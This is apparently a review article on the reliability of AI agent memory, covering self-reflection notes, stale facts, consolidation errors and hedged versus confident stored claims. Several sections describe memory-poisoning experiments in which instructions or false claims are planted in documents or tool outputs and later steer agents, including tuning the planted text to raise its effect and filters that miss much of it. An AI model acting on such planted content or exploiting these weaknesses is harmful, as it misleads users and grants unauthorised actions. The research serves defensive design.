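Of the 50 tasks that the agent failed at least once, 16 had frozen memories. None of the 121 notes on those tasks named the task's object. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, but all 14 notes were about a tomato and a microwave.

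The measures are rough, because an agent could repeat a note that is correct, and a note can leave out the object without being false ("search the drawers more carefully"). But the tomato notes clearly describe a different task. To find out whether such notes caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks and wiped the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two tasks on the first try that had taken seven and eight trials in the old logs. It failed each of the other 14 tasks ten times in a row, so bad notes can't have been the only obstacle in those tasks.

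Even the two successes call for some caution, because the paper's numbers seem inconsistent. It lists between 2 and 14 trials to solve each of the 16 tasks in the old logs, with twelve tasks taking ten or fewer, but it also counts none of the 16 as solved within ten trials with standard memory. If the first set of numbers is right, the agent once solved most of these tasks despite its notes, and the old and new runs are not closely comparable. The study makes a good case that stored explanations can trap an agent, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

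The researchers next used a small program, instead of the model, to diagnose the failures. It searched the log for actions that had returned "Nothing happens" and for actions that the agent had repeated in a loop, and the model then had to explain those failures. The share of notes naming the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than it had with no memory. The new prompt also restated the task and included an instruction to name exact objects, which may account for much of the 86%. With the original method, GPT-4o-mini named the right object in all 142 of its notes but still solved only two tasks.

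In programming tasks, a failed test identifies the case that went wrong. Of the programming problems that needed notes, 17% had frozen memories, compared with 32% of the household tasks and 82% of the online shopping tasks, where the agent learned only whether it had passed or failed. This is consistent with specific feedback producing better notes, although the tasks differ in many other ways. When the researchers added the failing test to the prompt for the four frozen programming problems, the agent gained one solution and lost another.

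A sensible design would at least store observations separately from explanations. It would record "The payment system rejected the $450 refund" separately from "The customer's card had expired," which the model may have invented. An agent that stores only the explanation has lost what it would need to reconsider it. Benchmark results give another reason not to trust an agent's own lessons. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites SkillsBench, in which curated instructions raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points, while instructions that agents generated for themselves lowered them by 1.3.

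### Facts that have gone out of date

No check made when a memory is saved can catch a fact that becomes false later. Suppose the shop raises its refund limit from $200 to $300. Every stored episode in which the agent correctly refused a $250 refund is now a bad example, even though it passed every test when the agent saved it.

Cui and colleagues note that an agent will apply stale lessons if it keeps them all, but if it discards whatever stops working, it has to learn it again when the old conditions return. Their system, which they tried on share prices, compares how the model reasons with and without its stored rules, and logs when each rule helped or hurt. If a rule has a consistently bad record, the system keeps the rule and its log on file but stops showing the rule to the agent for forecasts.

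The system learned from five large US stocks between 2013 and 2016 and was tested on 2017. This process greatly improved its forecasts; without it, accumulated experience made them worse than no experience. A test of five stocks over one year is too small to justify expecting the same gains elsewhere. Still, retiring rules seems better suited to changing facts than the pruning of outdated memories in systems such as *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2026), because a pruned memory can't come back when the shop reverses its decision.

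Xiong and colleagues also tested agents on changing tasks by presenting three task types one after another instead of mixed together. The agents generally performed about as well as they did with the mixed order. But the change only made older records less relevant, so the result gives little reassurance about cases where a record becomes false, such as when a refund limit changes.

### Planted content: write policy, channel and store

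Some experiments plant a harmful instruction or a false claim in something the agent reads, such as a document, and then look for effects in later sessions. The agent's policy for writing to memory strongly affects whether it stores the planted content. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, running on the same model. OpenClaw, which writes to memory cautiously, stored planted content in 34% of cases, while HERMES, which writes more freely, stored it in 67%. For false claims worded as ordinary facts, the gap widened to 8% against 65%.

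Retrieval widened the difference. HERMES loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model decides to. Once stored, planted content affected a later session 65% of the time in HERMES and 17% in OpenClaw. Across both storage and retrieval, roughly one in twenty attempts to plant content influenced a later OpenClaw session, compared with more than four in ten for HERMES. The two programs also differ in other ways, so the write policy and the retrieval rule may not explain the whole gap.

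In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested the same agent with different memory systems. They planted one instruction in the first of several sessions and let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The table gives their results for GPT-5.6 Luna, in per cent, when all the tasks came from one area of work. It includes two systems not described earlier. Memora links extracted facts to the original episodes, and Letta keeps a core block of memory always in the agent's context.

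| Memory system | Runs that stored the content | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks where the agent acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 |
| mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 |

mem0 and Graphiti ended up in nearly the same place by different routes. mem0 stored the content less often, probably because its extraction step dropped it. Graphiti almost always stored the content, since it keeps whole episodes, but its search returns only the facts it has drawn from them. In one run that the researchers inspected, the episode held the planted text word for word and none of the returned facts included it. A designer can therefore keep a complete record without letting the agent act on all of it.

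These rankings are not fixed, since tuning the planted text to each system increased the effect in all five and raised Letta's rate from 15% to 46%. Deleting the original entry would also have left copies in place. In 18 to 40% of the tasks that retrieved untuned planted content, at least some of it came from entries that the system had written or altered after the first session.

A long history of harmless conversations offered some protection. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations, the agent acted on the planted content in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. With Memora, it still acted on the content at least once in 45% of runs. The longer history probably helped because more entries were competing for retrieval. True memories face the same competition, and so would a correction.

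The input channel seems to matter less than the write policy or the store. In *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, July 2026), a benchmark of 1,227 cases, planted content changed the agent's answer in 60.6% of cases when it came through the user's messages and in about 63.8% when it came from a tool or another agent. These figures are averages across ten models, one of which, GLM-4-32B, showed the opposite pattern.

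The comparison of stores counts against the advice to keep everything raw. Planted content changed the answer in 67.9% of cases when the store held messages as intact chunks of text, 63.1% when it held notes and summaries alongside the original messages, and 56.6% when it held separate facts. The order was the same for all ten models. An intact chunk keeps the planted claim together with whatever makes it persuasive, so a single retrieval brings back all of it. Splitting the message spreads that content over several entries, and the agent saw only the three best matches for each task.

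The "facts" in MemPoison are sentences that a program split apart without changing their wording. No language model interpreted them, so the test leaves out the damage that rewriting can do and doesn't show that rewriting makes memories safer. An eleven-point difference is also modest when even the best store failed in more than half of cases.

Intact text also helps agents recall old conversations, a benefit this comparison doesn't measure. At the end of the runs with a long history, Yang and colleagues asked each agent a question about the old conversations. Agents using A-MEM and Memora, which can pass on much of the original session text, answered correctly 77% and 75% of the time, compared with 70% for Graphiti and 64% for mem0. But planted content also affected later tasks most often in A-MEM and Memora. Keeping raw episodes for checking, while limiting which of them the agent can retrieve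 as guidance, looks like a better rule than letting the agent retrieve everything or storing only facts.

### Admission checks and their costs

Gao and colleagues included, as a control, an agent that refuses every new memory. Planted content changed only 3.7% of its answers, but the agent answered just 2.2% of questions that depended on a legitimate update. Every real admission check falls between refusing every memory and storing everything, and published results often understate the loss of legitimate updates.

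MemPoison tests a check that compares each new entry with trusted ones and rejects it if it appears to overwrite them. The check cut corrupted answers from 62.6% to 20.1%, while accuracy on clean tasks fell from 94.4% to 93.7%. But accuracy had little room to fall, because the check automatically let the background facts for those clean tasks into memory. MemPoison also set the adjustable filters to keep 85% of harmless memories, which means losing about one in seven. The check treats words such as "update" and "replace" as warning signs, so a genuine notice that the refund limit has dropped to $150 would look suspicious for the same reasons as a false one.

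**Outcome feedback** admits an episode only if the task went well. It's the best-supported check for an agent's own mistakes, if the scoring is reliable. It discards failures that might have held a lesson, and it can't check memories that no task has tested, such as a customer's preference for email. It can also let an error through. If the agent wrongly pays a $450 refund, the payment goes through and the customer is pleased, so the episode looks like a success until somebody audits the accounts.

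An agent can weight information by **source class**, trusting some channels more than others. Gao and colleagues tried this at retrieval, ranking users' messages above tool outputs and tool outputs above messages from other agents. The share of corrupted answers fell only from 62.6% to 52.4%. Useful facts also often arrive through low-ranked channels. The shop's agent probably reads the refund manual through a search tool, so this ranking would put the manual below a colleague's guess in the chat.

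**Corroboration** holds an entry until a second, independent source agrees. This should keep the $500 limit out of memory, but it would also delay anything people say only once, like an allergy or a new address. None of these experiments tested it properly, but Dash and colleagues found that repetition can be a poor substitute for independent agreement, since claims repeated across several inputs entered memory in 45% of cases in OpenClaw and 85% in HERMES.

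Filters that look for suspicious wording give limited protection. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested caught 68% of planted content and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text, but it caught only 43% of the planted content that read like ordinary information. Another filter flagged more than half of the harmless text and caught less than a quarter of the planted content.

How strictly an agent checks a memory could reasonably depend on what the memory allows it to do. The agent can store a preference for email immediately, since an error there would do little harm. It could hold a new spending limit in a separate store, outside ordinary retrieval, until the manual or a manager confirms it. This would lose fewer true memories than rejecting doubtful ones outright, but the agent would keep applying the old limit until then, even when the new one is right.

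## When to consolidate and what to keep unsummarised

An agent that stores only true episodes can still end up with false memories, because the model that rewrites the episodes makes mistakes. Suppose the refund agent has two correct records. It refunded $150 for a coat that was returned with a receipt, and $180 for a kettle that arrived broken. A careless rewrite could merge these into "approve refunds under $200". This rule leaves out the reasons for the refunds, so the agent may now pay a customer who has neither a receipt nor a broken item.

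How often this happens depends on the schedule (how many episodes accumulate before the model rewrites anything), the grouping (which episodes it rewrites together), and retention (whether the original episodes survive, and whether the agent can still use them). Many systems use a single default for all three, which is to fold each new episode into the existing memory as soon as the task ends.

### The same episodes on different schedules

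Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave a model the same episodes under three conditions:

- **One-pass:** the model reads all the episodes together and writes the memory in a single update.
- **Grouped:** the model does this separately for each type of task, and the program puts the results side by side.
- **Streaming:** the episodes arrive in small batches, and the model updates its existing memory after each batch, as a working agent would.

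Their main test used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. Each puzzle shows several coloured grids before and after a hidden rule has changed them, and the model must write a short program that applies the rule. The researchers generated the puzzles from six families, which differ in what the rule picks out, such as the largest object or everything inside a frame. Because they knew each puzzle's family and solution, they could trace a bad memory to the update that produced it.

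They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. Then they streamed the same puzzles back to it with the correct solutions, and it rewrote its memory after each one. After ten rounds it solved only 10 of the 19, or 52.6%. With one-pass consolidation it lost one puzzle at most: the main figure shows no loss even after 50 rounds, while an appendix gives 18 out of 19. (The paper's abstract has the model failing on 54% of these problems, but the main text and tables make it clear that roughly 54% is the share it still solved.)

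The drop from 100% probably exaggerates the damage. The 19 puzzles were included because GPT-5.4 had already solved them, but models vary between attempts, so it might have missed some on a second try even without memory. When the researchers repeated the experiment ten times, accuracy averaged 70.0% with one-pass consolidation and 55.8% with streaming. That 14-point gap is a fairer estimate of how much the streaming schedule lowers accuracy, since both conditions used the same puzzles.

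Results were similar on a wider set of 33 puzzles. On a single attempt, the model solved 58.5% of them without memory, 55.1% after one round of streaming and 38.5% after ten. With ten attempts at each puzzle, it solved all 33 at least once without memory, but only 20 after ten rounds. The selection of puzzles again favours the agent without memory, so the safest figure is the fall from the first round to the tenth.

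Other tasks gave similar results. On ALFWorld, the household simulation, streaming scored 17 to 38 points below a single pass over the same episodes. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, one method succeeded in 64% of episodes after consolidating 8 examples but in 20% after consolidating 128, no better than with no memory. Long prompts don't seem to be the cause, since accuracy fell by less than four points when the researchers padded prompts with unrelated puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens.

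More capable models don't escape the problem either. The researchers gave four newer models full control of their own memory, with freedom to inspect, revise and delete entries. These are the percentages of 50 puzzles that each one solved:

| Model | No memory | Best result (step) | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 (32) | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 (64) | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 (64) | 22 |
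| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 (128) | 18 |

All four models improved and then declined. Some of each decline is an artefact, because the highest of many noisy scores will usually be above the last one. The first and last columns make a better comparison. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished ten points below their scores with no memory, GLM 5.2 finished level, and Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points ahead. With 50 puzzles, ten points is only five puzzles. These results are good evidence that strong models can waste or spoil a useful memory, but they don't show that memory always ends up doing harm.

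### How correct episodes become wrong rules

Zhang and colleagues found three ways in which consolidation went wrong, although every episode in the main experiment was correct.

The model sometimes grouped episodes that had little in common. In one run, after ten rounds with the 19 puzzles from all six families, the memory contained a single entry, which described how to find a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out the objects inside. That method worked well for one family. The researchers then gave the model a new puzzle in which the rule was to erase every object of one colour. The program it wrote without memory passed all ten test grids, but the one it wrote with memory looked for a frame, produced an empty grid and passed none.

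Rewriting also removed the conditions under which a lesson applied. One entry about objects inside a frame kept its general method through each rewrite, but each one swapped an old exception for a newer one. The entry originally included a note that some puzzles also require a mirror image. A later version replaced this with a step for recolouring, and the final version replaced that with a step for moving the objects. In another run, the smaller GPT-5-mini took a lesson about recolouring the largest object and rewrote it 50 times. The first version mentioned size, but the last referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", which is too vague to be useful.

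Finally, memories built from a narrow range of examples fitted only those examples. When the researchers kept giving the model puzzles from one family, it still solved exact repeats but did badly on simple variations. Similarly, a support agent that handled only coat returns for a month might store a rule that every refund needs the original hanger.

Including failed attempts can make a model's memory worse. In one run that also showed the model its failures, it treated a code fragment that recurred in them as a deliberate rule and wrote an elaborate entry about shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes, though no puzzle involved anything like that. The researchers had expected the model to use the failures to remove bad entries.

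Consolidating each type of task separately did less damage than consolidating everything together, and memory declined faster when a batch mixed several types. This complicates the comparison with brains, because complementary learning systems theory recommends mixing old and new experiences. A neural network can learn from a mixture through thousands of small adjustments to its weights, whereas a model that writes a text memory has to select which episodes each sentence covers. It therefore seems sensible for agents to collect evidence from many different episodes but sort it by type before writing a rule.

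Sorting takes time, though. When the model could choose which puzzles to store, it needed 71 steps, or 568 examples, before its store covered all six families. An agent that must write a general lesson after every task will often write one before it knows what kinds of task there are.

### Which part of the update does the damage

A streaming update compresses new episodes, shows the model the old memory while it writes, and lets it edit old entries. Zhang and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. In each variant, GPT-5.4 updated its memory after every puzzle, and the researchers then tested it on 50 new puzzles from the same families. Without memory, it solved 38.6% of the new puzzles.

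| What the model could do at each update | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old entries freely | 43.2 |
| Add entries while seeing the old ones, but not change them | 50.0 |
| Add and delete entries, but not edit them | 64.0 |
| Add entries without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
| No consolidation; keep the episodes | 76.6 |

The table only partly supports the researchers' conclusion that editing entries in place is the most damaging single step. Banning in-place edits alone gained about seven points, no more than the usual variation between runs of the ordinary method. Larger gains came from letting the model delete entries or from hiding the old memory. But when each update covered eight puzzles instead of one, hiding the old memory no longer helped. The model also couldn't spot duplicates, so it wrote nearly five times as many entries and eventually overran its context window.

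The add-and-delete variant looks the most practical of these. The agent either keeps an old entry unchanged or deletes it, so a lesson can't gradually lose the conditions under which it applies.

Fewer, larger updates also helped. With free rewriting, accuracy at step 400 was 43.2% when each update covered one puzzle, 47.8% with eight and 59.0% with 32. Even with 32, accuracy was well below the 76.6% the agent reached by keeping its episodes.

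These puzzles had fixed rules, so they couldn't show the downside of delaying consolidation. An agent that consolidates slowly is also slow to drop a wrong rule, so it should read recent episodes alongside its rules.

### Wrong claims that survive rewriting

Showing the model its old memory matters for lasting errors because a false claim in one version can pass into the next without any new evidence. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, call this self-consistency bias, which they define as the persistence of incorrect claims that were already in the incoming memory. Making a new mistake doesn't count. They studied agents that keep one running summary and rewrite it at every step:

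pₜ = f(g, pₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here pₜ is the new summary, g is the current subtask, pₜ₋₁ is the previous summary, aₜ₋₁ is the agent's last action and oₜ is its current observation. The observation covers only the present, so the model has to take most of the past from pₜ₋₁. That is useful when pₜ₋₁ is right, but if it wrongly records a step as complete, the next observation may contain nothing to contradict it, and every later summary can repeat the error.

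In the example the researchers examined, even contradictory observations didn't always correct the summary. The summary placed the agent in a bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The next summary corrected the room but kept the substance in the pot, and this false claim survived several more updates despite repeated observations of an empty pot. The claim then became vague and eventually disappeared, although no summary ever recorded that the pot was empty. The corrected location became wrong again later in the episode.

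The location error that returned is a small example of what the third test for a lasting error looks for, a false memory that comes back after later consolidation. The pot example shows why a missing claim is weaker evidence of repair than a correct one. Before the claim about the substance disappeared, the agent might have acted on it or based another belief on it.

All this comes from a single episode that Choi and colleagues selected after the fact, from an agent built on a model with only three billion parameters. The episode shows that the failure can happen but not how often, and larger models may well be better at detecting an empty pot. The researchers also tried four additional training objectives. The best one raised the agent's score on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks, which are simulated science experiments, from 45.2 to 49.0, but the researchers didn't measure whether it reduced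 the number of persistent false claims.

They add that a summary discarding most of the past will lose truths as well as errors, so an experiment has to count both.

### How well plain episodes do

A designer might avoid the damage from rewriting by keeping the episodes. Zhang and colleagues tested this using three possible actions: retaining an episode as it was, deleting an entry, and consolidating several episodes into a general lesson. One group of agents had to consolidate in every round and could carry no episodes forward. Another could choose freely among the three actions, and a third could only retain and delete.

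Agents that were free to choose what to store quickly filled their store of episodes and wrote few lessons. The episodes supplied nearly all of the benefit of memory. When the researchers let the agent read only its lessons, it did no better than with no memory. An agent that could not write lessons matched or beat one that could.

The case for keeping episodes is much stronger than the case for letting the model decide when to consolidate. According to the abstract, free choice doubled accuracy compared with forced consolidation, but the averages over ten runs are much less impressive. At step 400, free choice was about six points ahead of forced consolidation when each update covered one puzzle, but eight points behind with eight puzzles and four points behind with 32.

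Unsummarised episodes also did well outside the puzzles. In four repeats on ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 52% of tasks without memory and 91% with its full set of past attempts. Three methods that distil lessons from the same attempts reached 57% to 75%. On AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, the results were closer, and a consolidated memory was best for two of the four models.

Two features of the experiments limit what we can conclude from these scores. The researchers placed every stored entry in the context window, so the agents never had to search a large store for the right episode. The ALFWorld episodes also weren't strictly raw, because a model had already condensed each attempt into a description, a cleaned-up sequence of actions and some advice, although no model had merged separate attempts. For that benchmark, at least, the comparison is evidence against merging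 and repeated rewriting, but it provides little evidence about the harm of summarising each episode once.

### Why agents still need consolidation

Zhang and colleagues don't think storing episodes is a long-term answer. An agent that works for years will accumulate more episodes than it can read, and separate episodes are hard to combine into a method for a new kind of task. The second problem mattered less for their puzzles, because each new puzzle came from a familiar family and the stored solutions included working code. A support agent may not be able to work out how to handle a cancelled concert from a thousand chats about coats and kettles.

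Old episodes can also mislead. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. MemPoison found that planted content did the most harm in stores of intact messages, which is another reason not to let an agent retrieve everything.

What an agent needs, then, is consolidation that can go back to the evidence. *Auto-Dreamer* is a system built along these lines. After each session, one model writes short entries and links each to the full record of the session. Every few sessions, a second model, the consolidator, takes a selection of entries and replaces them:

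B* = (B \ R) ∪ S

B is the whole memory, and R is the selection, which contains the newest entries and any older ones the agent has recently retrieved. The consolidator reads R as evidence, can look up the linked session records, and writes a new set of entries, S. The new memory, B*, is B with R removed and S added. The consolidator never edits an entry in place, and an entry in R stays active only if the consolidator writes it again in S.

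The researchers trained the consolidator by rewarding it for memories that helped an agent succeed. To help set the reward, they also hid some entries at random and tested the agent without them. Entries earned little credit if hiding them didn't hurt performance, and they counted against the consolidator if hiding them improved performance. This selects for usefulness rather than truth, so it has the same weakness as using outcome feedback to decide which episodes to admit to memory.

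On ScienceWorld, Auto-Dreamer succeeded in 41.1% of tasks, compared with 34.1% for the next best of ten alternatives, with a memory about a twelfth of the size. Its lead was smaller on ALFWorld (60.2% against 58.4%) and negligible on WebArena, a test of using websites (52.3% against 52.0%). With an untrained consolidator, the same system succeeded in only 31.4% of ScienceWorld tasks. The alternatives didn't include a plain store of episodes like the one that worked so well for Zhang and colleagues, and no experiment removed the consolidator's access to the session records, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from consulting those records.

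The best consolidation schedule varied by task. On ScienceWorld, consolidating every ten sessions worked better than every one, five or twenty. With too few sessions, the consolidator had little to compare, and with too many, it had more material than it could handle. On ALFWorld, the schedule made only about five points' difference.

Auto-Dreamer's consolidator sometimes replaced specific memories with general advice, which helped resolve a contradiction but did harm when a task depended on the details. The memory held two incompatible claims, that the crocodile was the animal with the longest lifespan and that the sea turtle was, because earlier tasks had offered different animals to choose from. The consolidator dropped both claims and wrote that the agent should compare the animals available, which helped the agent solve the next task. A rule that kept the newer claim would have preserved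 an error. In another task, the agent had to examine an alarm clock under a lamp. The trained consolidator had replaced the locations of such objects with general advice about examining things, and the agent searched the wrong desk until it failed.

Consolidation can miss a false entry. If the rule "approve refunds under $500" is old and the agent hasn't retrieved it lately, it won't be in R, so consolidation won't change it. Consolidation can replace the rule only after a customer's request leads the agent to retrieve it again.

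### Anthropic's dreaming and the old store

Anthropic sells a similar process under the name "dreaming", as part of Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents. The feature's documentation, *Dreams*, describes a background job that reads an existing memory store and between 1 and 100 transcripts of past sessions. The job merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries and adds new lessons. It writes the results to a separate store and leaves the old one unchanged. A developer can inspect the new version, then adopt or discard it. The feature is a research preview, and developers have to request access.

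Leaving the old store intact protects against errors in consolidation. If a dream merges the coat and the kettle into one bad rule, the owner still has the two original entries. The owner could also catch the problem before customers do by running the same test requests against both stores before switching. The service allows the developer to attach the new store alongside the old one, but this weakens the protection because the agent can still retrieve the old versions of entries the dream corrected.

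In November 2026, Anthropic gave its reasons for the design in *The components of agent memory* (2026). An agent has to decide what to remember before it knows what will matter, and dreaming lets it review that decision later. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) summarises an example in which Claude, playing the video game Pokémon Red, had noted the wrong location for a building and repeatedly followed the note into the same traps. A dream corrected the note by comparing it with the log of the original session, and Claude then got through that part of the game.

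That is a single success, and the other reported results are suggestive at best. In the same game, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files and won one badge, while Claude Fable 5 kept nine files and won four. Fable 5 is a far stronger model, so the number of files may have had little to do with the result. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026) describes a better comparison, which tested one model, Claude Opus 5, on 25 questions about company documents. The model met 61% of the grading criteria with both search and a wiki of linked summaries, and 53% with search alone. This supports keeping summaries with their sources, although 25 questions is a small test. On another task, where finding a single document was usually enough, the wiki brought no clear benefit.

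Dreaming could also carry an error further. Like LightMem, it keeps the latest value when entries conflict, so a colleague's guess could replace the manual's limit. The words "I think" are in the transcript, but they can help only if the dream reads that transcript. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* also promotes dreaming for pooling what several agents have learned, so a wrong limit could spread to agents that never spoke to the colleague.

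A dream is also the wrong tool for a specific correction. Developers can give it general instructions, but Anthropic warns that a request to change a particular sentence will usually have no effect. The shop's owner would have to edit the entry directly. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that the service saves a permanent version of a memory at every change, so the owner can reverse the edit. But the transcript that mentions $500 still exists, and if the next dream reads it, the owner should check the limit again afterwards.

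## Keeping doubt and source in the stored record

When the refund agent stored "the refund limit is $500", it left out the words "I think", the speaker and the date. The entry looks the same as one the agent might have written after reading a new page of the manual. Anyone who finds it a month later has no reason to doubt it, because the agent dropped the details that would have raised doubt.

Extraction prompts encourage models to leave out doubt and source. The ordinary prompt in Kwon's *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) calls for "short standalone statements" that a later agent can rely on. The simplest way to make a statement stand alone is to cut its conversational context, including who said it and how sure they were.

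The loss can also stop an agent from finding out it is wrong. In an example from *Belief Memory* (2026), an agent stores "API X failed", meaning that a call to outside software didn't work. The agent then becomes less likely to try that software again, so it misses the successful call that would have contradicted the memory. Similarly, a refund agent that treats the $500 figure as settled has no reason to check the manual.

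### Confident and hedged versions of one false memory

Kwon tested how much the wording of a memory matters, using an agent that controls access to a company's resources. Each resource requires viewer, editor, admin or owner clearance, from lowest to highest. The agent can grant a request, deny it or escalate it to a person. A fictional employee, Alice, is a viewer, but the agent's memory lists her as an admin. Kwon worded that false memory in seven ways and tested each version on five models. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model wrongly granted.

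| Wording of the memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, with "a user states" | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, with a forged "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| Rumor has it Alice is an admin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
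| A user thinks Alice is an admin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded but never verified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that treats Alice as a real admin scores 81%, a figure that depends only on the mix of requests. Expressing doubt made a large difference with every model, but naming the source made almost no difference except with Haiku. For the refund agent, this suggests that "a staff member said the limit is $500" would offer little protection and "a staff member thinks the limit is $500" would offer much more.

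Some hedges barely change a model's decisions. With "Alice is reportedly an admin", four of the five models granted as many requests as with the flat statement. Sonnet granted 19 of these requests, even though it noted the weak evidence in its written reasoning for 18 of them. GPT-5.4, a newer model that Kwon added for comparison, wrongly granted an average of only 5% of requests across three hearsay wordings, so this weakness may fade as models improve.

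A false memory can also make an agent too strict. When Alice was an admin but the memory listed her as a viewer without any stated doubt, all three models Kwon tested denied every legitimate request. So the models were following the unqualified statement rather than leaning towards granting access.

### How often memory systems drop the doubt

Kwon next gave mem0 and LangMem five casual messages about Alice's promotion. Both products rewrote all five as unqualified facts, such as "Alice was promoted to admin last week." A third store kept each message word for word.

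That contrast is less informative than it looks. The five messages were casual but expressed no doubt that could be lost, as in "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday." The word-for-word store was also bound to score zero, because it put "user:" in front of every message and Kwon counted a memory as rewritten only if it had no word of attribution.

A smaller test on Zep's hosted graph is better evidence because it used real hedges. It tried each type of wording in twelve cases. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a plain fact, but it did so with "rumor has it" eleven times and with attributed claims all twelve times. It also kept the original messages, but an agent could still find the unhedged version in the graph.

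Keeping the original words may not be enough. When agents read from the word-for-word store with no added warning, Sonnet granted no requests it should have refused, but the other four models wrongly granted as many as they did with the rewritten facts.

Kwon also tested a memory that had once been true. Early in a conversation, somebody mentioned that Alice was an admin, but she later lost that clearance. When the conversation included the change, both products recorded it and the agent, running on Sonnet, wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened elsewhere, the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. No product could have stored a correction it never received, but neither indicated that the old fact might have expired. Kwon did not test a correction that arrives in a later conversation, which is probably how the shop would correct its refund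 limit.

It helps to tell the model that writes the memories to preserve doubt and source. When Kwon told the extracting model to keep hedges and attributions, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements that were originally confident. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, found a similar improvement with seven models, most of them newer than Kwon's. Each model had to store a marked claim, and in 56% of cases the resulting memory implied more authority than the source had. An instruction to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement reduced this to 10%, with almost no loss of legitimate claims.

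### Labels, warnings and a second source

A developer who can't change how a product writes its memories might attach a warning to them instead. In another run of the access task, the flat false memory led all five models to wrongly grant 77% of requests. Kwon then added a note saying that nobody had verified the record. Wrong grants fell to 18% with Sonnet and 33% with Haiku, but only to 71% with Llama, and not at all with GPT-4o-mini or Qwen.

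With the same note on correct memories, Haiku escalated 74% of the requests it should have decided and Sonnet escalated 42%, while Qwen's behavior didn't change. The note made some models more cautious with true and false memories alike, but it couldn't have helped any of them tell the two apart, because it was identical on both.

Kwon attributes the uneven results to how easily a model can separate a note from the confident sentence beside it. This fits the table above, where including "recorded but never verified" in the claim itself nearly eliminated wrong grants. But the two experiments used different wordings, so position may not be the whole explanation.

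Wrong grants fell to zero on every model when a stronger warning was added, instructing the agent not to trust the record and to escalate any decision that depended on it. But when Kwon repeated the test with a correct memory, every model escalated every request, which had the same effect as switching off refunds. The models were following the instruction, since the memory was their only evidence of Alice's clearance.

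The agent needed evidence besides the memory. When Kwon gave three of the models a staff directory to check the memory against, they made every decision correctly without escalating any. They denied access when the directory contradicted the memory and granted it when the two agreed. The directory also overrode a flat memory with no warning, so the warning did not make the difference.

The directory was always right, though, and the agent's instructions called it authoritative. In practice, a second source can be out of date. If the shop has raised its limit and nobody has updated the manual, an agent that checks the manual will wrongly refuse the $450 refund. Kwon's scenarios were also all constructed, so the percentages do not estimate how often the problem occurs in practice. Most scenarios ran at temperature 0, a setting at which a model gives nearly the same answer each time, but a rerun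 at a higher temperature gave the same broad pattern. Three of the five main models also date from 2024.

Zhan and colleagues got much better results from labels. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations in which the same claim came from the user in one conversation and, in the other, from a source that couldn't authorise the later action, such as an outside document. With a flat memory, models took the action in 50% of the unauthorised cases and 49% of the authorised ones, so they couldn't tell the two apart. Describing the source in words only reduced unauthorised actions to 41%. A structured label showing whether the source could authorise such an action reduced them to 6%, while authorised actions rose slightly to 54%. A general warning that memories can be unreliable cut both kinds of action to 26%.

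These labels differed between the two conversations in each pair, which is presumably why they worked and Kwon's uniform note did not. They were also correct by design. In a fuller test, a model assigned the labels itself, and unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, with no loss of authorised actions.

The labels recorded who had spoken but not how sure they were. Zhan and colleagues' policy treats anything the user states directly as authorised, but not anything that comes from a tool. Both this policy and Gao and colleagues' ranking of sources would put the colleague's guess above the manual. A shop would need a policy based on who can set refund limits.

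### False permissions in long histories

A refund limit is a permission, because it determines what the agent may do without asking. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, tested how accurately memory reflects changing permissions. In their benchmark, EAL-Bench, one model reads a company's messages, which contain no attacks, and maintains the memory. Another model sees only that memory and a request, and decides whether to act. A separate program tracks who has permitted what, so the main scores don't depend on a language model's judgement.

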